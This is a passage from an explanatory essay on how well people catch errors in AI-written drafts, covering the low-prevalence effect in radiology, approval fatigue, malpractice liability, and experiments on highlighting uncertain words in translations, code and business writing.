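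These are one editor's estimates, and Trattner found that none of the newsrooms had measured how much effort checking takes. Bergens Tidende says that, as far as it knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way, but it wouldn't know about errors that nobody noticed. Trattner discloses directing a research centre that the newspaper and its owner help fund. Still, the comparison with office work is suggestive. In a survey by the software company Workday that Trattner cites, employees reported spending nearly 40% of the time AI saved them on rework. In an office, the person checking often did none of the original work, so they must first find out what a correct answer would look like. A radiologist who opens a finished draft before reading the image is in much the same position.

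### Rare errors

In a typical visual-search experiment, people look for a letter T among many Ls and report whether they found it. When researchers make the T appear less often, people miss a larger share of the Ts, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that began this research, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of searches with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

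Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found the same pattern among radiologists. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists at one hospital, slowly enough that only about 1% of all the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed only 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible enough to find.

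A laboratory session also differs from clinical work in other ways, and this experiment can't rule those out as causes of the gap. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely cause, because radiologists should try harder when they think a real patient is involved.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see what changes when targets are rare. Rarity had no reliable effect on how well people could tell a target from something harmless. But it raised the amount of evidence they wanted before calling something a target by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Smaller studies reported larger increases, which suggests that journals have favoured striking results, so the true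 average is probably lower.

Reviewers who want stronger evidence before flagging an error should also raise fewer false alarms. In the mammography experiment, radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, although chance could explain that difference. Whether fewer false alarms make up for more misses depends on how much harm a miss does. Missing a cancer may kill the patient, whereas letting a slightly odd phrase pass in a translation does little harm.

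Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Radiologists checking AI drafts seldom get such immediate feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect on reviewers.

Reviewers may also miss a kind of error because it is rare, even if they often find other kinds. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who corrects clumsy wording every day might miss the one draft in a thousand that names the wrong lung.

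Adding more reviewers may not solve the problem, because a majority vote will miss any error that most of them miss. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labeling data were also more likely to miss targets when targets were rarer. Combining several people's judgments usually reduced misses, but not in one version of the experiment where 10% of items were targets and individuals missed more than half of them.

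#### Boredom or a stricter standard?

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different account of why rarity matters. Sixty people each completed 1,420 searches for a coloured T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of searches for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most analyses mind wandering explained most of the low-prevalence effect.

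If this is right, rarity and fatigue are closely related, because a long run of searches with nothing to find is boring. But some results don't fit mind wandering as the only cause. People whose minds had wandered were slower to decide that no target was present and raised more false alarms, whereas low prevalence made people faster and reduced false alarms. Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably also has a direct effect. They used simple letters and relied on people to report their own inattention, so the balance between mind wandering and rarity's direct effect could be different for someone reading a medical report.

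Saving effort may also be part of the explanation. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards reduced the low-prevalence effect, as they should if people weigh costs and benefits. But when reward and rarity conflicted, rarity had the stronger influence, though bigger rewards might have changed that. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn, which is one reason to consider planting errors so that reviewers encounter them more often.

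### Repeated approvals and pay by volume

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving one request after another. It is a particular problem with AI agents, which stop to ask the user for permission during multi-step tasks. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve each prompt to keep the agent working and gradually stop reading what they approve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity, which sell such agents, consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability of control through user approval.

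This is evidence that the companies take the problem seriously, but it doesn't measure the catch rate. The same document reports that, in Anthropic's usage data, experienced users let the agent proceed without asking more often than beginners did, but also interrupted it more often. Some may have switched from reading every request to watching for signs of trouble, which could be a better use of their attention.

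Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether a reviewer disagrees with the AI less often over time. A drop in disagreement could mean that the reviewer is tired or that the drafts have improved, and as with other acceptance figures, you can't tell which from the number alone.

Even a well-rested reviewer may have a financial reason not to read closely. Counting repair time, the careful reviewer in the example above finishes four or five drafts an hour and the trusting one about 60. If both earn a fixed fee per draft, the trusting reviewer earns about 13 times as much per hour. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to remove targets that discourage scrutiny, such as targets for output volume.

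Other people bear most of the consequences of missed errors. Suppose the reviewer takes only 60 of the 600 minutes into account, perhaps because the rest is another department's problem. The threshold then rises to 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. When one draft in ten is faulty, this reviewer has no reason to check, even if they know the true error rate. Professional pride or concern for patients may keep many reviewers checking anyway, but telling reviewers about errors could fail to make them check if they don't bear the consequences.

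### Legal exposure

The law could make reviewers bear more of the consequences. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, says in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) that health care providers in most US states remain liable when an AI tool goes wrong. But mock-jury studies suggest that the legal risk depends on whether the doctor agreed with the AI.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 members of the public. Participants read about a radiologist who missed an abnormality and decided whether the radiologist was liable. In one of the two cases, the abnormality was bleeding in the brain.

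| What participants read about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often it misses | 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

The figure for disagreement comes from Bettelheim (2026). *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* also reports that in the other case, a missed lung cancer, 79% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Fewer participants ruled against a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI if they learned the AI's error rate.

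The results give a cautious radiologist a reason to keep every finding the AI reports, including false ones, but no extra reason to look for findings it left out, because missing a finding together with the AI carried no more legal risk than missing it alone. Fear of a lawsuit might therefore make reviewers more cautious without making them read the image more closely. Bernstein told Bettelheim that one concern is defensive medicine, in which doctors order follow-up scans and exams that patients may not need.

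A second experiment suggests that the order of work matters to jurors. In it, the AI always found the brain bleed and the radiologist always missed it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains that some of the 282 participants read about a radiologist who looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, while others read about one who looked both before and after seeing the AI's result. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 people (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist looked once, and 74 of 140 (53%) did when the radiologist looked twice. The 53% figure is close to the result without AI.

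AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see a single reading as passive deference to the AI. This doesn't fit the study's case very well, because the radiologist in it overruled the AI. Participants may have thought that a radiologist who looked twice was more careful. The researchers didn't ask participants why they decided as they did, or test whether a second reading helps when the AI misses the bleed. Participants read a short written case online, and a real jury might decide differently after hearing both sides.

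Reading twice also takes longer, so a radiologist paid per report would give up income for this protection. In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for a different kind of protection, laws that would shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. The AMA argues that responsibility should lie with whoever is best placed to understand and reduce a tool's risks. Such laws could give developers a stronger reason to improve their drafts, but would remove one of the reviewer's reasons to check them.

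### Do better models make review harder?

As models improve, errors become rarer, and people miss a larger share of rare errors. The remaining errors may also be harder to see. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts detected 55% of the errors when ratings were off by four points, 41% when they were off by three and 29% when they were off by two. If a better model makes mostly small mistakes, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them even when they are just as attentive.

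Organisations may also respond to better drafts by producing more of them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents already generate plans, explanations and results faster than people can review them. They also draw on Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and becomes less able to step in when the machine fails. A radiologist who hasn't written a report from scratch for years may find it harder to see what a draft has left out.

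When errors are rarer, reviewers miss a larger share of them, but there are also fewer to catch. At the miss rates Evans and colleagues found, radiologists reading 1,000 mammograms would miss 60 cancers if half the mammograms showed cancer (12% missed), but only 3 if 1% did (30% missed). For the number of missed errors to stay the same, the miss rate would have to rise as fast as the error rate falls, and in these experiments it rose much more slowly.

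But reviewers can also choose to spend less time checking, and then the miss rate can rise faster. Here is what Lijo's formula gives for a reviewer who always knows the true error rate, with the same costs as before.

| Drafts with an error | Minutes of checking | Catch rate | Drafts sent out with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% |
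| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |

As the model's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer saves more than 11 minutes per draft, but the share of faulty drafts that go out doesn't change. Below the threshold of 0.85%, the reviewer stops checking, so that share falls with the model's error rate. The reviewer catches a smaller share of errors as the model improves, which is reasonable here because the time saved outweighs the harm from the extra errors missed. But if the organisation uses the saved time to send out ten times as many drafts, ten times as many faulty ones will reach patients or clients.

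Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust AI agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act partway through a complicated plan. That difference is smaller for drafts, which the reviewer can read in full before anyone uses them. The bigger obstacle to learning how far to trust drafts is that reviewers may never find out how often the drafts are wrong.

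The trusting reviewer who checks for 50 seconds catches only 15% of errors. One draft in ten contains an error, so this reviewer finds one in about 1.5% of drafts. That is close to the 1% they expected, so their experience seems to confirm that they were right to skim. According to Lijo, someone would have to check 352 drafts thoroughly and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. Skimming 352 drafts without noticing an error is much weaker evidence, because skimming would miss most of the errors.

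## Does marking the doubtful parts of a draft help?

Lijo's formula describes a reviewer who has no idea where in a draft an error might be. A mark shows that reviewer where to look first. If a radiologist sees the word "left" shaded and goes straight back to the image, finding the error takes seconds instead of minutes, and checking is worth the effort even when few drafts contain errors.

Experiments show a smaller benefit than this suggests. In the most careful study of professional translators, those without marks repaired 44% of planted errors and those with marks about 60%. Marks based only on the probability a model assigned to its own words have mostly failed to improve people's final work. They did help in one experiment, where the researchers had arranged for the model to assign low probabilities exactly where it was wrong.

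### How a system decides what to mark

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the simplest kind of mark shades the tokens whose probability was low. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, shaded a token red if the natural logarithm of its probability was below −1 (a probability under about 37%) and pink if it was below −0.5 (under about 61%). When a word consists of several tokens, the designer has to combine them. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, averaged the logarithms and defined a word's uncertainty as

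1 − exp(average log-probability).

A word made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 therefore has an uncertainty of 1 − √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.4.

Token probability measures how predictable a word is, so a system that marks improbable words can flag harmless ones and miss errors. Suppose an AI drafts this sentence for an insurance company whose policy allows 60 days for claims: "Regrettably, we received your claim after the 30-day deadline." The model could have opened with "Unfortunately", "We are sorry" or many other phrases, so "Regrettably" might have had a probability of 5%. Deadlines of 30 days are so common that "30" might have had a probability of 90%. A system that marks everything below 50% would shade "Regrettably" and leave the incorrect "30" unmarked.

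Another method is to run the model several times and mark whatever changes. If half the versions of the letter gave 30 days and half gave 60, this method would mark the number. But if the model has learned the wrong deadline, it will write "30" every time, so the error will go unmarked. *SpanUQ* (2026), which proposes a way of estimating uncertainty for separate passages, calls this a blind spot because disagreement is lowest when a model repeats the same false claim in every version.

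Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) used a variant for translation in *QE4PE*. They kept the translation fixed and had the model recalculate each word's probability ten times, randomly switching off parts of the network each time. They marked the words whose probability varied most. A word like "Regrettably" might be improbable in all ten calculations, so it would correctly go unmarked.

Marks can also come from a separate model trained on people's annotations or edits. XCOMET, which is widely used in translation research, learned from translations in which people had annotated the errors. It predicts which words are wrong and how serious each error is. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, instead recorded which parts of AI-written code programmers changed, and marked those parts for other programmers. Such an "edit model" predicts what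 people will change, so its marks include matters of taste and miss errors that people tend to overlook.

Finally, a system can use a model to rate the text. Villavicencio and colleagues had the model that wrote an answer output its uncertainty as a percentage, but they note that models are often overconfident when they are wrong. Other models can rate the text instead, or write out objections to it. This should help if their mistakes differ from those of the model that wrote it. If all the models have wrongly learned that insurance claims are due within 30 days, none of them will flag that deadline in the letter.

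### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of marks that fall on errors, and recall is the share of errors that get marked. If a draft contains 10 errors and the system marks 20 places, 6 of which are errors, its precision is 6/20, or 30%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. Marking more text usually raises recall and lowers precision.

Researchers often combine precision and recall in a score called F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here F1 is 40%. A system that marked 8 of the 10 errors and put only 2 marks on sound text would have an F1 of 80%.

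To calculate either figure, someone has to decide what the errors are, and experts disagree. Sarti and colleagues asked three professional translators to correct the same machine translations, treated as errors the words that at least two of them changed, and tested how well different methods predicted these words. They scored each method by its average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the method ranks the errors above the other words.

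| Source of the prediction | English to Italian | English to Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Low token probability | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| XCOMET | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Fluctuating probability | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| One of the three translators (average) | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The fluctuation method did better than XCOMET, although it wasn't trained on human annotations. But even a professional whose own corrections helped define the errors scored only a little over 0.5. If a system marked exactly the words one good translator would change, that translator's colleagues would still consider many of them fine.

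### Professional translators with and without marks

QE4PE involved 42 professionals. Six made the corrections just described and 12 later judged quality, so 24 did the main editing, half of them into Italian and half into Dutch. Each edited 64 short documents, a mixture of social media posts and biomedical abstracts totalling about 8,700 words. Sarti and colleagues first measured how fast the translators worked, so that they could put one fast, one average and one slow translator in each group of three. In each language, one group worked under each of these conditions:

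- no marks
- marks on the words that at least two of the three earlier translators had changed
- marks from XCOMET
- marks on words with fluctuating probability

The marks from human corrections represent the best case, a system that already knows what experts would change.

Marks didn't make translators consistently faster, and speed varied much more between individuals than between conditions. All the translators later edited similar documents without marks. Compared with that later work, two-thirds of those who had worked with marks were slower with them on biomedical texts, taking up to twice as long, but two-thirds were faster with them on social media posts, working up to three times as fast. Sarti and colleagues think translators may stop to check terminology when a medical term is marked, whereas they can quickly fix a clumsy phrase in a post.

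Italian translators edited more of the text with marks than without (12% to 16% versus 5%), while Dutch translators edited less (9% to 11% versus 14%). Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may play a part. But only three translators per language worked without marks, so the pattern could also arise if those three Italians happened to edit lightly and those three Dutch translators heavily.

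Before producing the marks, the researchers planted 13 serious errors in the translations, such as swapped numbers, corrupted acronyms and a missing negation. Independent translators also counted the errors that remained in a sample of the finished texts. The last two columns of the table give the average number of major errors per translator.

| Source of the marks | Planted errors marked | Planted errors repaired | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
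|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | none | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| Human corrections | 65% | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| XCOMET | 62% | 60% | 28 | 30 |
| Fluctuating probability | 100% | 60% | 42 | 18 |
| Unedited machine translation | | | 55 | 39 |

The planted errors give the best evidence in favour of marks. Six translators worked under each condition and each had 13 errors to find, so the rates correspond to about 34 repairs out of 78 without marks and 47 to 49 with each of the three kinds of mark. But the gain depended on the error. Nobody working without marks corrected the wrong acronyms in one biomedical passage, while between a quarter and just over half of those with marks did. Marks didn't help with the missing negation, which reverses the meaning of a sentence. Three of the six translators without marks repaired it, and two or three of the six did with each kind of mark.

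The fluctuation method marked every planted error, yet translators left 40% of them in the text after seeing the marks. Translators considered most of the marked text sound and changed only 20% to 25% of it, so after dismissing several marks in a row, they had some reason to dismiss the next. The planted errors may also have been easier for the method to detect than real ones, because the translation model hadn't written them and so probably gave them a lower probability than its own mistakes.

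Marking did not consistently reduce ordinary errors. Marks from human corrections produced the best result in Italian and the worst in Dutch, and the fluctuation method did the reverse. The Italian translators with fluctuation marks changed more than twice as much text as those without marks but left more than twice as many major errors. As with Reviewer B in the worked example, their extra changes did not correct more errors, although with three people in each group, one poor editor could account for this.

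Most translators said the marks did not influence their editing or help them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Several called them "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". The figures for planted errors suggest that the marks helped more than the translators thought. Still, translators would probably switch such marks off if their company introduced them.

### How accurate do marks have to be?

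If false marks teach people to ignore marks, more accurate marks should help more. In *Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output*, Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues (2021) tried to find out how accurate marks must be to be useful. They asked 16 professional translators and one translation student to edit 32 sentences machine-translated from English into German. Some marks came from a real system with an F1 of 63.5%, about the best available then. The researchers simulated better systems by adding errors to the correct labels.

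| F1 of the marks | Average helpfulness rating (1 to 9) |
|---|---|
| 63.5% (real system) | 1.5 |
| 75% (simulated) | 3.25 |
| 85% (simulated) | 7 |
| 95% (simulated) | 8 |

Participants worked faster as the marks became more accurate, at least up to 85%, and their final versions came closer to a reference translation. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that marks need an F1 of at least 80%, which falls between two of the levels they tested.

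The experiment had no condition without marks, as the researchers acknowledge, so it shows that accurate marks are better than inaccurate ones, but not that marks with an F1 of 85% are better than none. The measure of quality also favours accurate marks, because the researchers derived the marks from the same data as the reference. A translator who changes exactly the marked words will move closer to the reference even if the original wording was just as good.

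A threshold of 80% may also be unattainable where professionals disagree about what needs changing. In QE4PE, even marks based on the agreement of several professionals gave mixed results, and few translators who had them found them useful. Accuracy still matters, though. In a 2019 study by Ramírez and colleagues, cited in *HoT* (2025), good highlights made people faster at classifying texts, while poor ones made them less accurate.

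Shenoy and colleagues also compared plain red and green with a range of shades meant to show how sure the system was. Participants preferred the shades when the marks were accurate. But for the simulated systems, the researchers had chosen the shades at random within red and green, so a display can seem more informative to reviewers even when the added detail doesn't help them find anything.

### Marks in AI-written code

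Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 30 programmers at a large technology company three small Python tasks, with up to ten minutes for each. Each task started from a faulty solution by Codex, an OpenAI model from the early 2020s. One solution had no marks, one had marks on improbable tokens, and one had marks from the edit model, which shaded tokens that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed. The researchers set the thresholds so that both methods marked about the same amount of code.

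| | No marks | Improbable tokens | Edit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes per task | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Automated tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters the programmer added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Programmers were significantly faster with the edit model's marks than with marks on improbable tokens, and they typed less than they did with no marks. The difference in tests passed looks large but could be due to chance, so the edit model may or may not have made the code more correct. Marks on improbable tokens gave no benefit on any of these measures.

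One task, writing a number in base 7, shows why. Codex's program put an extra "0" at the end of every result. The edit model marked only that "0", while the other method marked ordinary Python words such as "class", "if" and "return", which were all correct. A model is unsure wherever a programmer could equally well write something else, such as when naming a new variable, and code has many such points.

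The same task also shows a weakness of good marks. Deleting the "0" made the program pass every test, but it then failed in one case that no test covered. Three of the nine programmers with edit-model marks submitted this version, as did five of the 21 others. Those with edit-model marks submitted it after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 for those with improbable-token marks and 7.5 for those with no marks. The numbers are too small to show that the marks caused the mistake, but a programmer who fixes the marked character and sees the tests pass has little reason to keep looking.

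This edit model could also draw on people's earlier repairs of the same programs, an advantage no real tool has. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) tries to produce marks without that advantage. It takes a faulty program written by GPT-4o, finds a minimal repair, and uses the difference between the two versions to label each token and line as right or wrong. In the paper's example, the only fault is a ">=" in the third line. A model trained on many such pairs can then estimate how likely each line of a new program is to need changing.

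Reviewers may need better marks because the errors have changed since Codex. One Codex solution contained syntax that doesn't exist in Python, a mistake current models rarely make. An error in a modern draft is more likely to be a misunderstanding of what the program is for, which may not appear in any particular line.

### Marks in business writing

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an experiment by Accenture and MIT in which highlighting had a clearer benefit. Research professionals at Accenture (140 of them, according to Fortune (2024)) wrote two executive summaries of company profiles, using as much or as little of a ChatGPT draft as they liked. Orange marked statements that might be untrue, and purple marked text that matched the prompt and other sources. A blue list below the draft gave information from the prompt that the draft had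 left out. One group saw all three colours, another saw only orange and blue, and a third saw none.

People without marks missed 31% more errors than people with marks in the first task and 10% more in the second. These percentages are relative, so if people with marks had missed 10 errors in each task, people without marks would have missed about 13 in the first and 11 in the second. We can't calculate from these percentages what share of the errors each group caught.

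The effect on omissions was much larger. The group without marks noticed 17% of them, compared with 48% of the group with all three colours and 54% of the group with orange and blue. Shading can't mark missing text, so a list of omissions is a sensible solution, but the system needs information about what the draft should have contained. The prompt supplied that information in this experiment. A radiology system doesn't have it, so if it missed a nodule when it wrote the draft, it will probably also leave the nodule off the list.

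The purple marks, which indicated that a passage was probably right, seem to have slowed readers without helping them. People who saw all three colours took 43% longer than people who saw no marks on the first task and 61% longer on the second, but they noticed no more omissions than people who saw only orange and blue. The orange-and-blue group wasn't significantly slower than the group without marks.

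The experiment probably overstates what an actual product would achieve, because the highlighting tool was hypothetical and people had helped place the marks. Participants' final texts were also 60% to 80% identical to the draft. Like the translators, participants didn't notice much benefit. Stackpole reports in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* that they were no more likely to say the highlighting had made them more accurate, which the researchers interpret as overconfidence.

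### Colour-coded confidence in chatbot answers

Colour-coding an AI tool's figures by confidence can make people much more likely to choose correctly when the tool is wrong. In the second experiment in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), 120 people used a search tool based on GPT-3 to compare the size of pairs of cars. In the last comparison, the tool tended to give a wrong figure for cargo space. Of the people who saw plain text, 26% chose the right car. When the tool showed figures with a probability of 50% or less in red, 53% chose correctly, and when it also showed the more probable figures in green, 58% did.

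The marks worked because they led people to ask a follow-up question. In the groups with marks, 15 of the 31 people who began the last comparison by asking for the complete answer then asked a useful second question, compared with 2 of 19 in the group without marks. The conditions were unusually favourable to the marks. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for the easier comparisons, so that it would be confident and right, and had chosen a final comparison where it was likely to be unsure and wrong. The mark also fell on a single number, which people could check with one more question. A mark on "30" in the insurance letter would be just as useful, but a method based on token probability wouldn't put one there.

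Marking the doubtful parts helps less without such arrangements. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI answer that was right half the time. People could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw uncertainty marked by red shading on improbable words, another by a percentage for the whole answer, and a third by a diagram with a percentage for each step of the argument. A control group saw no sign of uncertainty.

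Shading the words raised people's agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0% of cases. Agreement rose both when the answer was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%) and when it was wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%). The marks therefore seem to have made the AI more convincing in general, without helping people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, at 64.8% with shaded words and 65.7% in the control group.

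A different drawback of the diagram was that people who saw it followed links less often (in 32% of cases, compared with 56% in the control group) and searched the web less. They were less confident in their own answers, but no more accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram made people feel able to judge the answer without consulting other sources. This is a serious problem for a reviewer, whose job is to compare the draft with something outside it.

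Bo and colleagues found that shading had nearly the opposite effect on agreement. Their 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They gave their own answer, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and answered again. On the logic questions, shading improbable words made people more likely to keep their own answer when the advice was wrong. They also seemed somewhat less willing to accept good advice, but that difference could be due to chance. Accuracy didn't improve significantly.

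Perhaps people who had already chosen an answer took the red words as a reason to keep it, while those who hadn't were reassured by how much of the text was unshaded. The experiments differ in too many other ways to tell.

In Bo and colleagues' experiment, a plain sentence telling people to verify the information did better than shading. They divided the share of good advice that people accepted by the share of bad advice they accepted, so a higher ratio means better judgment. On the logic questions, only the sentence improved this ratio significantly. None of the changes improved it for the beans. Bo and colleagues warn that the sentence may stop working once people have seen it many times, and each participant saw it only four times.

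Physicians may make better use of such signals than laypeople. In a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues with 72 AI-trained physicians, a traffic-light rating based on three AI models raised the average score by 7.6 points. That gain is large enough to matter, since flawed advice had lowered scores by 14 points in their earlier trial. But the average could have risen because physicians trusted good advice more readily, not because they got better at catching errors.

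### Do marks draw attention away from unmarked errors?

The main objection to marks is that people may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which describes a tool that highlights fallacies in web pages, connects this to the "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some statements make the others seem more accurate. One of the tool's users raised the same concern. If the effect is strong, marks could help a radiologist correct a marked "left" but make an unmarked, false "heart size normal" harder to notice.

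The strongest support for this objection comes from the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, in which readers missed many more of the cancers the software failed to outline when they used it than when they did not. However, the software is supposed to outline every cancer, so an image without outlines implies that the breast is healthy. Leaving a sentence in a draft unmarked implies less about whether it is correct, particularly if the reviewer knows how rough the marks are.

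The programming experiment shows no sign that programmers neglected unmarked code. When they saw marks from the edit model, they kept 87.1% of the unmarked tokens. Vasconcelos and colleagues don't report how often programmers kept those same tokens when nothing was marked, but the rate can be roughly worked out from their other figures. The model marked about 23% of tokens. When programmers saw no marks, they kept 53.5% of those tokens and 79.3% of all tokens, so they must have kept about 87% of the rest, the same as with marks. Comparing the 87.1% with the overall 79.3% would be misleading, because the unmarked tokens were mostly the sound ones.

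In QE4PE, Dutch translators who worked with marks changed less of the unmarked text than those who worked without them, while Italian translators with marks changed more. This was true for every kind of mark and both kinds of text. In social media posts, for example, Dutch translators with XCOMET marks changed 8% of the unmarked text, while those without marks changed 17% of the same text. The Italian figures were 18% and 6%. All these comparisons depend on the same three translators without marks in each language, and a change isn't necessarily a correction.

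The planted errors allow a more direct test, because XCOMET left three of them unmarked in both languages. Translators with XCOMET marks corrected 36% of these three errors and translators without marks corrected 39%, but the results varied widely between errors. One error was text that the researchers had added to a translation. All six translators without marks removed it, but only half of those with XCOMET marks did. Another was a wrong acronym, which about a quarter of the translators with XCOMET marks corrected and none of those without marks did. The same passage contained a second wrong acronym, which XCOMET had marked in Italian, and a translator who noticed one probably corrected both. Marks can therefore draw attention to nearby errors as well as away from distant ones.

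In the Accenture and MIT experiment, the researchers left some errors unmarked to test attention. MIT Sloan Management Review doesn't report a separate result for those errors, so we don't know whether people with marked drafts missed more of them.

Marks can be worthwhile even if people neglect unmarked text. Suppose that, as in QE4PE, reviewers catch 44% of errors without marks and 60% of the errors that are marked. If the marks cover 62% of errors, the catch rate for unmarked errors can fall from 44% to 18% before reviewers do worse overall. If the marks cover only 30%, it can fall only to 37%. Marks that miss most errors are therefore risky, even when most of the marks are right. The automatic marks in QE4PE covered between 21% and 36% of the text that translators changed, so on ordinary errors a small amount of neglect may be enough to cancel the benefit.

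### Designs that protect unmarked text

The simplest remedy is to tell reviewers what a missing mark means. SpanUQ recommends stating in the interface that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee correctness, and avoiding any visual sign that unmarked text has been verified. That is a reason not to shade "safe" passages green, though the evidence is mixed. Green shading did no harm in the car comparisons, but the purple marks at Accenture slowed people down without an evident benefit.

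Designers can also mark inconsistencies in a draft, which don't depend on the model's confidence. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, and it proposes software that detects and highlights such inconsistencies. If the insurance letter mentioned a 30-day deadline in one paragraph and a 60-day deadline in another, the software could mark both, even if the model was confident about each. It would miss an error that the draft repeats consistently.

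Many reviewers want to know why a passage is marked. Programmers in the experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues complained that they couldn't tell whether to delete the marked code, add to it or rewrite it. Sarti and colleagues suggest combining marks with proposed corrections. Giving a reason might help reviewers dismiss false marks faster and make them less likely to ignore correct ones, but they would also have to check any proposed correction, since it is AI output too.

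Microsoft's design guidance page *Visual uncertainty highlighting* uses the edit-model marks as an example of good practice. It also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and tells designers to test them with actual users. The Dutch and Italian translators behaved differently with the same interface, so a test with one group of users may not predict what another will do.

Another option is to show the marks only after the reviewer has read the draft. Iffy-Or-Not proposes moving the control that displays its highlights to the end of the text, so that people first read everything without guidance. A reviewer would then read the unmarked sentences before learning which ones the system doubts. The paper also warns that people who have already formed a view of a text may resist correcting it when the marks appear.

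## Should reviewers form a judgment before they see the draft?

Even if the marks stay hidden until the end, the reviewer still reads the AI's draft before forming their own judgment. If judgment comes first, the radiologist records what the X-ray shows before opening the draft.

In two of the main experiments, designs of this kind made people less likely to follow the AI both when it was wrong and when it was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. In another experiment, radiologists who had recorded a correct view gave it up about a third of the time when the AI contradicted it.

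### How a first judgment works

Suppose the radiologist writes "fluid on the right, heart normal, nodule in right lung" and then opens the draft, which begins "Small left pleural effusion". The note and the draft disagree about the side, and the draft omits the nodule. Without the note, the radiologist would have to spot the wrong side in a fluent sentence and notice that a sentence about the nodule was missing. The note also makes it harder for the radiologist to believe afterwards that they had thought "left" all along.

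Writing a note before seeing the draft only works if the note is specific enough. A note containing only the word "effusion" would match the wrong draft. When the note and the draft differ, the note may be wrong, so the difference is a reason to look at the image again.

Designers have tried several versions of this idea, some much weaker than others:

- Full first judgment: the reviewer records an answer, sees the AI's, and can then revise.
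- Delay: the AI's answer appears after a fixed wait, in the hope that the reviewer will think about the case in the meantime.
- Help on request: the AI's answer stays hidden until the reviewer asks for it.
- Alert on disagreement: the reviewer records an answer, and the AI responds only if its own answer differs.

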